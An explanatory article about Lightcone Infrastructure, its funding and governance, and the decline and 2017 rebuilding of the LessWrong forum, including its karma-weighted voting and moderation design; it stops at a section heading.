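# Lightcone Infrastructure and the rebuilding of LessWrong

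## What Lightcone Infrastructure is and who has paid for it

Lightcone Infrastructure is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California. It runs LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, and Lighthaven, a campus of several buildings where other groups hold conferences and courses. Its small staff also design websites for other people's books and reports, and write software that helps philanthropists divide up grants. Lightcone builds community infrastructure for safeguarding humanity's long-term future, according to an entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers). Community infrastructure means shared websites, venues, offices and funding tools, which help other people's work but produce little research themselves.

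Lightcone Infrastructure takes its name from physics, where the future light cone of an event is everything that light from it could still reach, and so everything the event could influence. The organisation's donation page describes a human future that might span "billions of flourishing galaxies", and the chance that humanity will not survive the century. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation, stated the aim more practically in *Lightcone Infrastructure*, a 2024 proposal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to fund. He planned to reduce risk from AI, mostly by building things for people who do good work on the problem to use.

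### LessWrong and the people around it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a place for essays on how people reason badly and how they might reason better. The rationalist community, made up of people and groups interested in clear reasoning and often in risks from AI, grew up around the site. Its name does not refer to the philosophers who held that knowledge comes from reason rather than the senses. Many members live in or near Berkeley, which partly explains why a team of web developers renovated a hotel there.

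Many of them worry about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or humanity intend. They argue that if the problem goes unsolved, very powerful AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment, and he and others at MIRI looked after LessWrong until about 2012. Development and moderation then declined. Habryka began writing new forum software in 2017 and relaunched the site late that year.

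LessWrong posts, comments and users collect points, called karma, from readers' votes. Karma helps determine what other readers see, and Lightcone also cites it to donors as a sign that a programme has produced good writing.

### What Lightcone runs

LessWrong is the oldest part of Lightcone. In 2018 the team added the AI Alignment Forum, a subset of LessWrong for research on the technical problems of alignment. Both run on ForumMagnum, open-source software that the team wrote for the new LessWrong. The EA Forum and the Progress Forum also use it, and Habryka says the forum of Sam Harris's meditation app Waking Up does too.

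Lighthaven occupies the former Rose Garden Inn. Researchers and training programmes work there, and outside organisations rent it for events. Lightcone also runs a few events itself, including LessOnline, an annual gathering of bloggers, and Inkhaven, a residency whose participants must publish a post every day. The budget Habryka posted on Manifund allocated $1.4 million of the year's $2.7 million to LessWrong and other online work, $0.9 million to Lighthaven after its expected earnings, and the rest to overheads.

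Lightcone's grant software began with the S-Process, which it built with the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Several evaluators each estimate the value of giving more money to each applicant, and a program combines their estimates to divide the funds. In July 2026 Lightcone opened its own platform, which works on the same principle. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has served four times as an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, described the launch in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*. Anyone giving away at least $100,000 that year could join as a funder, and the organisers expected the first round to distribute about $20 million. Mowshowitz thinks well of the platform, but he was about to become one of its evaluators, who earn a fee on money given on their advice, and he has sat on the board of Lightcone's former parent charity.

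Of Lightcone's work, the general public is most likely to have seen the websites it makes for other people. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Astral Codex Ten is among the most popular with rationalists, listed several in *Open Thread 413* while promoting Lightcone's fundraiser. They include the sites for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that Alexander himself worked on; *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares; AI Lab Watch, which tracked the safety practices of AI companies; and *Deciding to Win*, a report on how the US Democratic Party should change. The last is the only one of the four that isn't about AI, and Alexander remarked that Lightcone had done it "for some reason".

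Much of Lightcone's work falls outside these categories. Since early 2021 the team has tried to take responsibility for the health of the whole community around AI risk, a policy Habryka calls "end-to-end ownership", and has looked for jobs that nobody else was doing. By his count it has helped with more than 5,000 meetups since 2017, mainly by running the web pages where organisers announce them. It has also made enemies by investigating other organisations. Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace spent over 200 hours looking into the collapse of Leverage Research, a research group with ties to the community, and shared the results privately. They published a second investigation, into a charity called Nonlinear, after former staff complained about how its leaders had treated them. Nonlinear disputed the account at length. The value of such work is hard to estimate, and much of it is confidential,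 so outsiders cannot easily judge whether it was done well.

### Legal form, board and staff

For most of its life, Lightcone was not a separate legal entity. It was a project of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches workshops on reasoning. The arrangement was a fiscal sponsorship, in which an established US charity receives a project's donations, employs its staff and answers for it to the tax authorities. In the Manifund proposal, Habryka explained the break from CFAR and wrote that he would run a new 501(c)(3), a US charity that pays no income tax and whose donors can deduct their gifts. Many of the staff would move with him, and others would work for the new organization under contract from CFAR.

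The new body, Lightcone Infrastructure Inc., had existed on paper since 2022. Its 2024 tax return (Form 990), reproduced on the website Siviq, shows that it began that year with $50. By December it had received $1,577,534, almost all of it in gifts, and had spent $818,217. The largest expenses were $220,439 for research consultants, $170,000 for research in Europe and $158,765 for Lightcone Rose Garden LLC, a company with the old hotel's name.

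Those sums cover only part of Lightcone in 2024. The corporation had three employees. CFAR still employed the rest of the staff, including Habryka, and invoiced the corporation for their time. Habryka went without a salary for most of the year, and the $3,000 listed for him in the return is the part of his wages that CFAR passed on in December. The corporation reported no land or buildings, so the campus was not on its books. CinnasVerses, a pseudonymous poster on a forum hostile to the rationalists, quotes a June 2026 LessWrong post according to which Lighthaven LLC owns the campus and Lightcone Infrastructure owns Lighthaven LLC.

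The return is therefore good evidence for the legal form but weak evidence for the finances. No outside accountant audited or reviewed the figures, and they cover much less than the $2.7 million a year that Habryka was budgeting for at about the same time. *Lightcone Infrastructure Inc*, an entry on Charity Navigator, which rates American charities, lists the same tax number and 501(c)(3) status but no star rating, because the raters have not received the data they need.

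Habryka was the only voting member of the board throughout 2024. In January 2025 he selected a board of independent trustees, Matthew Gray and Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027* and published it that April on a website Lightcone had made. He has also donated to Lightcone. He is not on the staff, and he and Gray can together outvote Habryka, which nobody could do in 2024. But he is also a close collaborator, which would matter to a donor who wants a sceptical board.

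By its own figures, Lightcone had six staff at the end of 2024, with salaries totaling about $1.4 million. It planned to hire one or two more people in 2026 if fundraising went well. Habryka remains in charge, though Mowshowitz has also named Rafe Kennedy as one of the leaders. Contractors do much of the upkeep at Lighthaven. The Manifund budget set aside $1.1 million for them and their supplies, compared with $0.3 million for the campus's core staff.

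### Where the money has come from

Customers pay for a large part of what Lightcone does. Lightcone says its Lighthaven campus earned about $3.2 million in 2025, roughly as much as all of Lightcone's donors gave that year, but the campus cost more than it earned. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum earn almost nothing and depend on donations.

For several years one of Lightcone's largest donors was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. Most of the money it directs belongs to Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In 2024 Good Ventures decided to leave some of the areas Open Philanthropy had been funding, including Lightcone's, and the support for Lightcone ended.

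The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is now the largest institutional funder. Its money comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. Lightcone built the S-Process for SFF, so it has been both a supplier to the fund and a grantee. SFF handles this by barring evaluators with close ties to an applicant from recommending money for it. Lightcone has many friends among the evaluators.

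The FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, supported Lightcone before the exchange collapsed in November 2022. FTX's bankruptcy estate later tried to recover money given to Lightcone (a clawback), and the two sides settled.

Individuals now supply most of the donations. In August 2026 the donation page for the year's fundraiser showed $1,458,355 from 69 supporters, against a goal of $2 million. The average is about $21,000 per supporter, so a few very large gifts probably make up much of the total.

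Lightcone Commons may add another source of income. The platform keeps 3% of the money that passes through it, which would be $600,000 on a $20 million round, before operating costs.

### From 2009 to the end of 2026

Most of the pre-2024 dates in this table come from Habryka's history of the project on Manifund. The tax return is the source for the incorporation and the board changes.

| Date | Event |
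|---|---|
| 2009 | Yudkowsky founds LessWrong |
| About 2012 to 2015 | MIRI stops maintaining the site; development and moderation dwindle |
| Late 2017 | Habryka launches the rebuilt LessWrong |
| 2018 | The team opens the AI Alignment Forum |
| 2021 | Lightcone opens shared offices in Berkeley for people working on existential risk |
| 2022 | Lightcone Infrastructure Inc. is formed in California; FTX collapses in November |
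| 2023 | The offices close; Lighthaven hosts its first large events |
| 2024 | The new corporation begins to take over from CFAR; Good Ventures withdraws |
| January 2025 | Gray and Kokotajlo join the board |
| April 2025 | The AI Futures Project publishes *AI 2027* |
| November 2025 | Forty-one writers attend the first Inkhaven |
| July 2026 | Lightcone launches Lightcone Commons |
| November 2026 | The results of the Commons' first round are public; another Inkhaven is under way |

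At the end of 2026 Lightcone is still operating and does more kinds of work than it did two years earlier. By mid-November Lightcone Commons had published a report on its first round of grants, and Mowshowitz expected the second round to conclude in January 2027. Lightcone's campus, Lighthaven, has continued to attract new kinds of guests. In the spring Alexander shared a call in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 431* for several dozen short-video makers to spend July there learning about AI safety. At the end of November he was a mentor at Inkhaven, and in *Open Thread 462* he promised to write a post a day alongside his pupils until 11 December.

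Lightcone's funding is unsettled. The August total was more than $500,000 short of the goal and only a little above the minimum of about $1.4 million that Lightcone had said it needed to survive the year.

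## Why the first LessWrong declined and why some wanted it rebuilt

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog that started in November 2006 with Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main writers. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts there as the first material for a new site where readers could register, vote and, within a few weeks, publish their own posts. He had arranged many of his essays into series to be read in order, which users called the Sequences. These gave the early site a common vocabulary and a set of arguments that everyone was supposed to know. Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain, joined soon afterwards, according to the EA Forum. More substantial posts went into a section called Main and shorter ones into another called Discussion. In the comments on *History of LessWrong*, a set of charts from 2018, one user remembers hundreds of new comments a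 day and having to write a program to keep up.

### The fall in numbers

*LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January 2017)* summarises traffic data that a researcher, Vipul Naik, got from the site's moderator Kaj Sotala. Google's software recorded 52.2 million page views over those eight years, about 18,000 a day on average, with a general decline from early 2012. (The site's own account, LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, puts the peak at "over 15,000 pageviews a day". A peak can't be lower than the average, so that figure is probably out of date or counts something narrower.)

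Page views are a poor guide to the health of a discussion, though. The most viewed post, "Don't Get Offended", had 681,000 views and a score of only 32, and a commenter pointed out that it ranked high in Google searches for those three words. "How to Be Happy" and "How to Beat Procrastination" were the next most viewed. Visitors from search engines can keep traffic up long after the regulars have left. Another commenter judged from the charts that traffic had not dropped below its 2010 level by the end of the period, even if commenting had.

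Participation figures look worse. In 2014 a worried user posted *[Meta] The Decline of Discussion*, with monthly charts of the Discussion section. The number of posts had been falling since 2011, and so had the total karma that readers gave out. Average karma per post held fairly steady, so there was no sign that posts were getting better as their number fell. The user left out every post with a score of zero or below and did no statistical tests, but later figures mostly agree. *Data Analysis of LW*, written in 2019 by a member of the new site's team, shows most measures peaking around 2011. They then held steady or fell slowly until 2015, when the team's "Great Decline of 2015-2017" began. By the end, almost nobody new was commenting, and the site came close to becoming a read-only archive.

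There were therefore two declines, a slow one from 2011 or 2012 and a steep one from 2015. Several popular explanations rely on causes that began too late to account for the first.

### What people blamed

Most of the evidence about why LessWrong declined is the recollection of people who were there. Much of it is in the 365 comments on *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus* (Salamon, 2016), posted on 27 November 2016. Anna Salamon, who had gone on from LessWrong to run the workshop nonprofit CFAR, asked the community to come back to one shared site, and readers replied with their theories of why it had left.

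The most common theory was that the best writers had left. The blogger Sarah Constantin, who had left to work at MetaMed, a medical research company run by several rationalists, described a sudden exodus. Yudkowsky had turned to AI research at MIRI and Salamon to CFAR, and others had followed them into those organisations. Yudkowsky was also writing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction that he published in instalments from 2010 to 2015. Alexander started his own blog, Slate Star Codex, in February 2013. Two popular later writers, lukeprog and So8res, stopped contributing regularly some time after MIRI recruited them.

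One theory is that LessWrong declined partly because it succeeded. People who met through the site moved to the Bay Area, shared houses and started companies, and then had less reason to talk on a forum. One commenter in 2014 wondered whether a website that teaches people to succeed must lose them once they do. Constantin also saw a less flattering pattern, in which accomplished members retreat to a "VIP island" and leave the younger ones with no one to learn from. The dates fit the theory fairly well, except that Slate Star Codex opened more than a year after participation peaked, so Alexander's move there could have deepened the decline but can't have started it.

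Readers also complained that there was too little new writing. When a 2016 survey asked former users what would bring them back, their written answers were overwhelmingly about content, and the survey's organiser concluded that better usability would not make up for the lack of it. The shortage tended to worsen because readers left when there was little to read, and writers then had less reason to post. Some would-be authors also found the site discouraging. One said that he had never been sure which subjects belonged there, and that the front page, full of news from MIRI and CFAR, looked like a corporate blog. Others had heard of newcomers who stayed away for fear of downvotes.

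Their fear had some basis. In June 2014 users began to discuss a campaign of mass downvoting, in which someone downvotes everything a chosen victim has written. The *Timeline of the rationality community*, which Issa Rice began, gives the main dates. Moderators banned the user Eugine_Nier for mass downvoting on 3 July 2014, and by December he had apparently returned as Azathoth123. A year later they banned another account, VoiceOfRa, for retaliatory downvoting. On 1 December 2016, days after Salamon's post, the site switched off downvotes, a change that was supposed to be temporary.

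A former moderator, Viliam, explained in the replies to Salamon why bans had failed. Moderators could delete comments and ban accounts, but they couldn't reverse the votes an account had already cast. They also couldn't see the sockpuppets, extra accounts that never commented and only upvoted the same person's active accounts. The active accounts used the karma they gained this way to bury posts by people Eugine_Nier disliked, and were banned only after the damage was done. Creating a replacement took about ten seconds. Viliam wanted an anonymised copy of the database to search for suspicious patterns, but the technical staff reportedly cited privacy when moderators asked for more direct access. The staff worked for Trike Apps, which had donated its programmers' time to build and maintain the site, so nobody could insist.

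At least one commenter thought this explained the whole decline. It can't explain the years before 2014 but better fits the steep fall after 2015, although nobody seems to have counted how many people left because of it.

The code made the problem harder to solve. LessWrong ran on a modified copy of the software behind Reddit, the link-sharing site, and the code had few comments explaining it. One experienced web developer described trying to add a page that would show administrators which users had voted on a comment, which the moderators needed. After reading the code for four to six hours, the developer estimated that this first small change would take another 10 to 15 hours, and gave up. Volunteers also had no way to know who would decide whether to accept their work, or when. But bad software probably didn't drive many readers away. Slate Star Codex outgrew LessWrong even though several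 of the same people called its comment section awful, with no votes and only a few levels of reply.

Quarrels over ideology are harder to date. LessWrong discouraged political discussion on the grounds that it makes people reason badly. A user called Alexandros, in a long reply to *On the importance of Less Wrong*, blamed this rule for the loss of Alexander, who had given it as one reason for starting his blog. Others thought the rule had been too weak. They said that committed partisans had tried to pull the site their way, and that some regulars had left for neoreaction, an online movement hostile to democracy. Several blamed newcomers who wanted to "debate philosophy" without having read the Sequences. Newcomers complained that when they raised objections they were told to read the Sequences, where they sometimes found the same objection, unanswered, in the comments.

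LessWrong's reputation also suffered from Roko's basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who failed to help create it. One commenter avoided mentioning that they had attended a CFAR workshop, for fear of being taken for one of "those basilisk people". These accounts come from memory and may make the early site sound better than it was. A user who complained in 2014 that arguing to win had replaced "cooperative mutual discovery" added that this might just be nostalgia.

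The last theory is that LessWrong declined because of wider changes in how people used the internet. Constantin thought that people everywhere were leaving blogs and forums for Facebook, Tumblr and other places that felt less official, where a half-formed thought was less likely to attract a harsh critic. Another user thought people online had generally lost interest in long arguments. Post lengths give the first idea some support. The median post was about 500 words on the old site, and about 300 in Discussion, compared with about 1,000 on its successor. The 2019 analysis suggests that the old site had served some of the purposes that Facebook later did. The second idea is hard to reconcile with the success of Slate Star Codex, where Alexander's long essays drew long comment threads in the same years.

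### The argument for one shared place

Salamon focused more on what the community had lost than on what had gone wrong. She started from the danger that humanity will not survive, which she called a "deadly puzzle". She thought the rationalists and effective altruists had a real chance of helping to solve it, and that to do so they would have to think "accumulatively", each person building on what others had worked out. They would need to think this way about technical problems in AI safety, the wider situation, and the habits of thought and conversation that make a group better at solving problems.

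She argued that a group needs a single conversation for that. People in such a conversation can reply to one another, use the same shorthand, build on arguments that the group has accepted as probably valid, and point out errors, expecting the author to either accept the point or answer it. It helps greatly if everyone is expected to have read the same set of posts. She called this a "Schelling" set, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people converge on the same choice without arranging it because each expects the others to choose it.

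LessWrong had once been such a place. By 2016, she wrote, good work still appeared, but someone at a gathering of five rationalists could no longer assume the others had read any particular post. There was no site where a writer with enough upvotes could count on a serious response, or where others would object if the writer later ignored the evidence against a claim.

Elo, another user, replied that good ideas still got around, and gave the example of "Crony Beliefs", an essay from outside LessWrong that many people in the community had read and were citing. Salamon agreed that it had spread but said this wasn't the main issue, because readers also have to know that others have read it. Someone who finds a mistake in the essay has little reason to write it down unless they believe that other people will press the author to reply if the criticism is right.

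A small calculation illustrates her point about common reading. If each of five people has an independent 0.8 probability of having read any given essay, the chance that all five have read it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If their conversation depends on three such essays, the chance that everyone has read all three is 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%. So a community can spread its best writing widely and still have to start most discussions from the beginning.

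Salamon also argued that writers wouldn't fix this by themselves, because a shared site benefits everyone who uses it while the disadvantages of contributing fall on each writer. A blogger who publishes on LessWrong gives up some independence and may lose readers, and someone in the thread warned that Google might treat the author's own copy as the duplicate and rank it below LessWrong's. Constantin, who supported the revival, hesitated to send her readers there because some of them disliked the site. Salamon proposed that people treat posting and commenting on the shared site as a civic duty, at least until enough others had joined.

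### The argument for leaving it alone

Some people thought the site had done its job. The first option listed in the 2014 post on the decline was to let LessWrong fade away or keep it as a library of its best articles and a noticeboard for meetups. A CFAR volunteer with friends across the Bay Area community told one commenter that "the best way to view Less Wrong is as an archive". On this view, Yudkowsky had wanted to create a community of careful thinkers who cared about existential risk, and he had succeeded. Its members were now busy with workshops, research institutes, group houses, Facebook threads and blogs, so saving the website for its own sake would be sentimental.

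Others doubted that a single central place was even desirable. One user observed that large movements usually have many centres. Another suspected that small groups meeting in person had produced most of the original thinking and that LessWrong had mainly spread it. The most fundamental objection was to Salamon's premise. One commenter doubted that rationalists were so much wiser than everyone else that they should concentrate on reading each other, and suspected a cultish preference for the in-group. Someone replied that economists mostly cite other economists, and economics has survived. That answers only part of the worry, since economists also face journals, rival departments and governments that test their advice.

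The case for leaving LessWrong as an archive is strongest for people who already knew the right people. Someone in the 2016 thread described helping a friend who had written a book that might interest rationalists. A few years earlier, the friend could have posted about it on LessWrong and reached nearly everyone. Now the audience was scattered across Tumblr, Facebook groups and personal blogs, and an outsider first had to find out who mattered and get to know them. In 2014, a user had similarly complained about having to follow many blogs. Neither anecdote proves that ideas got worse after people dispersed, and nobody in the debate had a measure of that. But the reply that insiders were well served does not refute Salamon's claims about newcomers and correcting errors.

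After Salamon's appeal, several well-known writers returned, and the site was busy again for a week or two. A month later the posts were decent but less inspiring, and the comments weren't very good. The traffic data, which run to 3 January 2017, end with a rise that is small compared with the fall since 2012. The site had also switched off downvotes in the same week, so it's impossible to tell how much of the rise Salamon caused.

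Her readers also discussed who should be in charge. Ownership was so unclear that Alexandros couldn't tell who ran the site. Salamon proposed giving a moderator known as Vaniver sole authority over it, and offered to take this up with Yudkowsky, MIRI and the head of Trike Apps. Another commenter thought authority would not be enough without money, arguing that LessWrong had flourished while MIRI and CFAR invested in it and collapsed when they stopped. The commenter compared its users to Jaguar owners who spend ten years asking for cupholders on a forum when nobody at the company has the job of fitting them. One programmer in the thread offered to rewrite the site from scratch in a year of full-time work for about $100,000.

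## The 2017 relaunch and how the new site ranks and keeps writing

The rebuilding of LessWrong began with slightly less money than that programmer's price. By September 2017 the project had $80,000 from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity behind the EA Forum, and $10,000 from Eric Rogstad, who also helped design the new software. By then Matthew Graves, the moderator called Vaniver, had the sole authority that Salamon had wanted for him. He had been trying to revive the site since 2015, but he lacked some of the skills and never quite had time to put it first. Oliver Habryka joined him in 2017 and did most of the work from then on. When the team published its first announcement, *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0*, Habryka and Ben Pace were working on the site full time and Graves was helping part time from MIRI.

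Habryka thought the old site had declined because nobody had the motive, authority and money to stop it. In his view, any forum decays unless someone is responsible for repairing it, and most of LessWrong's faults could have been fixed years earlier. He also blamed himself for putting off the work for months in the hope that Arbital, a new site for explaining difficult ideas, would solve the problem, although nobody at Arbital had promised that. He reckoned that even a small feature like link posts (posts that point to an article elsewhere) took three weeks to add to the old site, because it required permissions and a contractor who first had to learn the old Reddit code. With the new code, he could build it in an afternoon.

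### The beta and the vote

The team tested the new site at lesserwrong.com with a copy of the old posts and comments, and opened it to everyone on 20 September 2017. In *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20*, Graves promised that users with more than 1,000 karma would later vote on whether to move the new site to the old address. If they voted no, LessWrong would probably become an archive.

The vote came six months later. Graves wrote in *Leaving beta* that he would drop the move if more than half the votes went against it, but that the old site couldn't continue as it was. Regulars agreed that it felt like "an abandoned ghost town", and he worried that newcomers who arrived through an old essay would look at the recent discussion and leave. Trike Apps, which still ran the servers, was having trouble with security updates and wanted to be rid of the servers.

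One voter objected that the ballot had no option to migrate later. He wanted the team to fix the comment editor first, because it broke pasted links by treating underscores as formatting. An organiser of the San Francisco meetup reported that LessWrong was still its main source of newcomers, many of whom had come because the old site listed nearby meetups in a sidebar on every page. The new site had no such sidebar because its designers wanted each page to focus the reader on one thing, but they said they would look for another way to make meetups visible.

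Of the 376 people who could vote, 102 chose to migrate and 15 to archive, according to the *LW migration announcement*, which is 87% in favour on a turnout of 31%. Many non-voters had probably left years before, so the result is better evidence about the remaining regulars than about the people the team hoped to win back. On 22 March 2018 the old address began redirecting to the new site. Old links kept working, and users kept their karma.

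### Where a post appears

Habryka's main complaint about Facebook and scattered blogs was that people forgot good ideas a week after discussing them. He compared the community to a field of physics that had no journals and only one textbook, about ten years old. On the new LessWrong, good enough posts would join a shared canon, which would change when someone made a strong enough argument against part of it.

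Scott Alexander doubted that anyone could revive the site, partly because much of the old site's writing had been strange or embarrassing. Habryka agreed that it had been, but thought this was natural for any intellectual community with a steady supply of new members. He argued that computer science undergraduates also have naive ideas about their field, and learn by having someone explain what is wrong with those ideas. The best commenters he interviewed had taken three to six months to feel comfortable commenting often, and six to eight months to feel comfortable posting. He wanted beginners to be able to write bad essays without everyone having to read them.

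A new post first appears on its author's personal page, which works like a personal blog, and is shown to anyone who follows the author. Moderators can then promote it to the frontpage, a power the 2017 plan also gave to users with high karma. The founders didn't want LessWrong to become a place for political debate, and they considered an article unsuitable for the frontpage if its author mainly wanted to rally people to action instead of explaining something. Moderators also pick a few curated posts, about three a week in the original plan, which readers can receive by email. Readers' votes also affect how many people see a post.

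Posts on the frontpage compete on karma and age. Habryka took the method from Hacker News, a popular site for technology links, whose formula people usually give as

score = (karma − 1) / (age in hours + 2)^1.8

A day-old post with 61 karma scores 60 / 26^1.8, or about 0.17, while a four-hour-old post with 16 karma scores 15 / 6^1.8, or about 0.60, so the newer post ranks higher. The older post would need about 211 karma to tie. LessWrong can use different constants. A smaller exponent would keep good posts near the top for longer, but with any exponent above zero, even an excellent post eventually moves down the list.

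### Votes that grow with karma

*Improving on the Karma System*, a later critique, pointed out that the rebuilt site still relied on karma to promote posts, as Reddit does. The big change was that some people's votes began to count for more. In 2017 a vote was worth the base-5 logarithm of the voter's karma, because Habryka thought that people who regularly had good ideas were better at noticing other people's. In 2018 the team divided votes into normal and strong ones. Users on a computer cast a strong vote by holding the button down, a small inconvenience that the team hoped would limit how often people used strong votes.

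jimrandomh, one of LessWrong's programmers, and other contributors list the current weights on a help page. These are some of them:

| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

If Mei, who has 60 karma, and Jonas, who has 12,000, both give a post a normal upvote, it gains 1 + 2 = 3 points. If Mei strongly upvotes it and Jonas strongly downvotes it, it loses 9 − 2 = 7 points. It would take strong upvotes from five people with Mei's karma to cancel Jonas's strong downvote. Under the 2017 rule, Mei's vote would have been worth about 2.5 points and Jonas's about 5.8, so normal votes are now slightly more equal than the original votes were, and strong votes are much less equal.

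### The eigenkarma proposal

Habryka had first wanted something more ambitious. In a system he called eigenkarma, a vote would count for more if other trusted users had upvoted the voter. This is circular, since each person's trust depends on everyone else's, but Google had solved the same problem with PageRank, its method of ranking web pages by the links from other highly ranked pages. A standard way to write it is

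tᵢ = (1 − d)·sᵢ + d·Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·tⱼ

Here tᵢ is the trust of user i, sᵢ is the initial trust the system gives that user, wᵢⱼ is the share of user j's upvotes that go to user i, and d is a number below 1, usually 0.85 for PageRank. Solving these linear equations together gives each user's trust.

The purpose was to defend the site against trolls. One reader advised the team to give starting trust only to a few named accounts and not to worry about fairness, because anyone can create a thousand accounts. Under that design, a troll's sockpuppets would start with no trust and could not gain any by upvoting one another.

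Another reader thought eigenkarma would fail because "communities are excellent at collusion". This is partly right. Suppose two accounts give all their upvotes to each other, and the first also receives an amount of trust x from honest users. The first account's total trust is t₁ = x + 0.85t₂, and the second's is t₂ = 0.85t₁. So t₁ is x / (1 − 0.85²), or about 3.6 times what honest users gave it. Colluding multiplies the pair's influence, but the pair has no influence if x is zero. A supporter of the plan replied that Google had faced much more determined cheats and had kept adjusting PageRank, which is a fair answer if the site has the resources to keep adjusting too.

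The strongest argument against eigenkarma was that LessWrong didn't need it. One of Habryka's colleagues thought that most of the benefit came from having votes at all, that simple weights added a little, and that more elaborate schemes added hardly anything beyond that. He expected karma under simple weights and under eigenkarma to have a correlation of at least 0.8, and would have been fairly surprised by anything under 0.95, though nobody had checked. The team kept simple weights and built better tools for moderators. Moderators could now see who had voted for a post and cancel a user's past and future votes, neither of which Viliam had been able to do against Eugine_Nier.

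Others later pursued the idea. In 2023 volunteers at another group, Alignment Ecosystem Development, described a prototype in *EigenKarma*. The prototype built a separate web of trust for each reader from that reader's own upvotes, so two readers could see different scores on the same post. That would suit readers with unusual tastes, but it would also make karma a weaker sign of what everyone else had probably read.

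### Complaints about groupthink

Critics have worried since 2017 that the site would reward people for agreeing with existing users. When Habryka published his plans, one commenter urged him to test the design on outsiders whose help the community might want, such as psychologists, national security experts and synthetic biologists. Habryka replied that forums more often fail because they are boring than because they are weird. That is a better defense of LessWrong's odd manners than an answer to the commenter's main concern, that the team was building for the community it already had.

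Weighted votes made this concern more specific, and much of the argument has taken place on the EA Forum, which adopted the same system. *Poll* (Howard, 2025) describes a loop in which popular opinions earn karma, karma gives their holders stronger votes, and those votes push popular opinions up and dissent down. Howard's own strong vote was worth 6 points, compared with 2 for a user with between 10 and 100 karma. *Revisiting the karma system* adds that scores rise over time as more people gain strong votes, which favours recent posts. Its author had written fewer than a dozen posts and already had a strong vote worth 5. In *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*, users had to work out the weights partly from LessWrong's code, and one was dismayed that insiders could have 16 times the voting power of outsiders. At that time nobody on the EA Forum had 25,000 karma, and the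 strongest vote there was worth 9.

LessWrong users raised further problems when the site introduced strong votes. At the time, the software gave every new comment its author's strong upvote. Since most comments get few votes, one user thought a typical score reflected who had written the comment more than what readers thought of it. Some writers began removing this upvote from their own comments by hand. Another user pointed out that big votes aren't really anonymous, because someone whose comment suddenly loses nine points in the middle of an argument can guess who did it. That user had a powerful vote, felt reluctant to use it, and suggested a limit of about 5 points. Others objected that people who used strong votes constantly gained more influence than people who saved them for special cases.

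The team replied that it didn't want karma to measure how many people liked something, because writers who chase that number produce clickbait and tribal posts like those on the rest of the internet. One developer argued that on an ordinary site, crowds of strangers take over the voting whenever a thread becomes popular, while weighted votes let readers see what people who know the subject and the culture think. He thought weighted voting had, on average, helped LessWrong. The team rejected a limit of 5 because it would leave little difference between someone with 2,000 karma and someone with 200,000. It has also refused to punish people for how they vote, since that would mean discussing their votes in public.

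Defenders also say that the scale is roughly logarithmic, so each gain in influence takes much more karma than the last. This is true for most users. Habryka once described the weights as a rounded base-3 logarithm, which for 25,000 karma is 9.2 before rounding, close to the 10 in the table. For 500,000 karma the logarithm is 11.9 but the table lists 16, so today's scale gives users with the most karma more weight than his formula would.

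In *Vote power should scale with karma*, where EA Forum users discussed Howard's question, one user wrote that scaled votes help keep moderation sustainable and that he mostly agreed when a post fell below zero. His point about the moderators' workload is a good one, but his agreement with the results is weaker evidence, since critics would expect established users to approve of each other's downvotes. Someone could test the groupthink claim by recounting old threads with every vote worth one point and checking which comments move, but neither side in these arguments has offered that comparison. LessWrong has since added a separate agreement vote on comments, so readers can now reward a good argument for a conclusion they reject, though they don't have to use it that way.

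### Authors who moderate their own posts

The founders also planned to let trusted authors moderate the comments on their own posts, and in February 2018 they released new moderation tools. They wanted to win back writers like Alexander, who preferred the independence of his own blog. A blogger known for writing about social justice had told the founders that a comment section full of political quarrels would drive them away, even if their own posts avoided politics. This blogger banned people from their own blog for making them feel frightened or defensive, and wanted to be able to do the same on LessWrong. The founders also hoped that different authors would set different rules, so that readers could see which rules produced better discussion.

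Salamon had wanted a place where other people would object if a writer ignored evidence against a claim. But an author who can remove comments can remove the best objection, and readers may take its absence as a sign that nobody had one. The strongest argument for this power is that these authors already had it on their own blogs, and many of them would post elsewhere without it. A critic on LessWrong can also write a separate post, which the author can't delete. But fewer people will read it than would have read a comment under the original, and a newcomer with little karma will find it hard to get much attention. Author moderation therefore probably brings in more good writing and makes some of it harder to criticise. How much harder depends on how often authors use the power, and the founders' plans included no way of measuring that.

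### The yearly review, tags and the wiki

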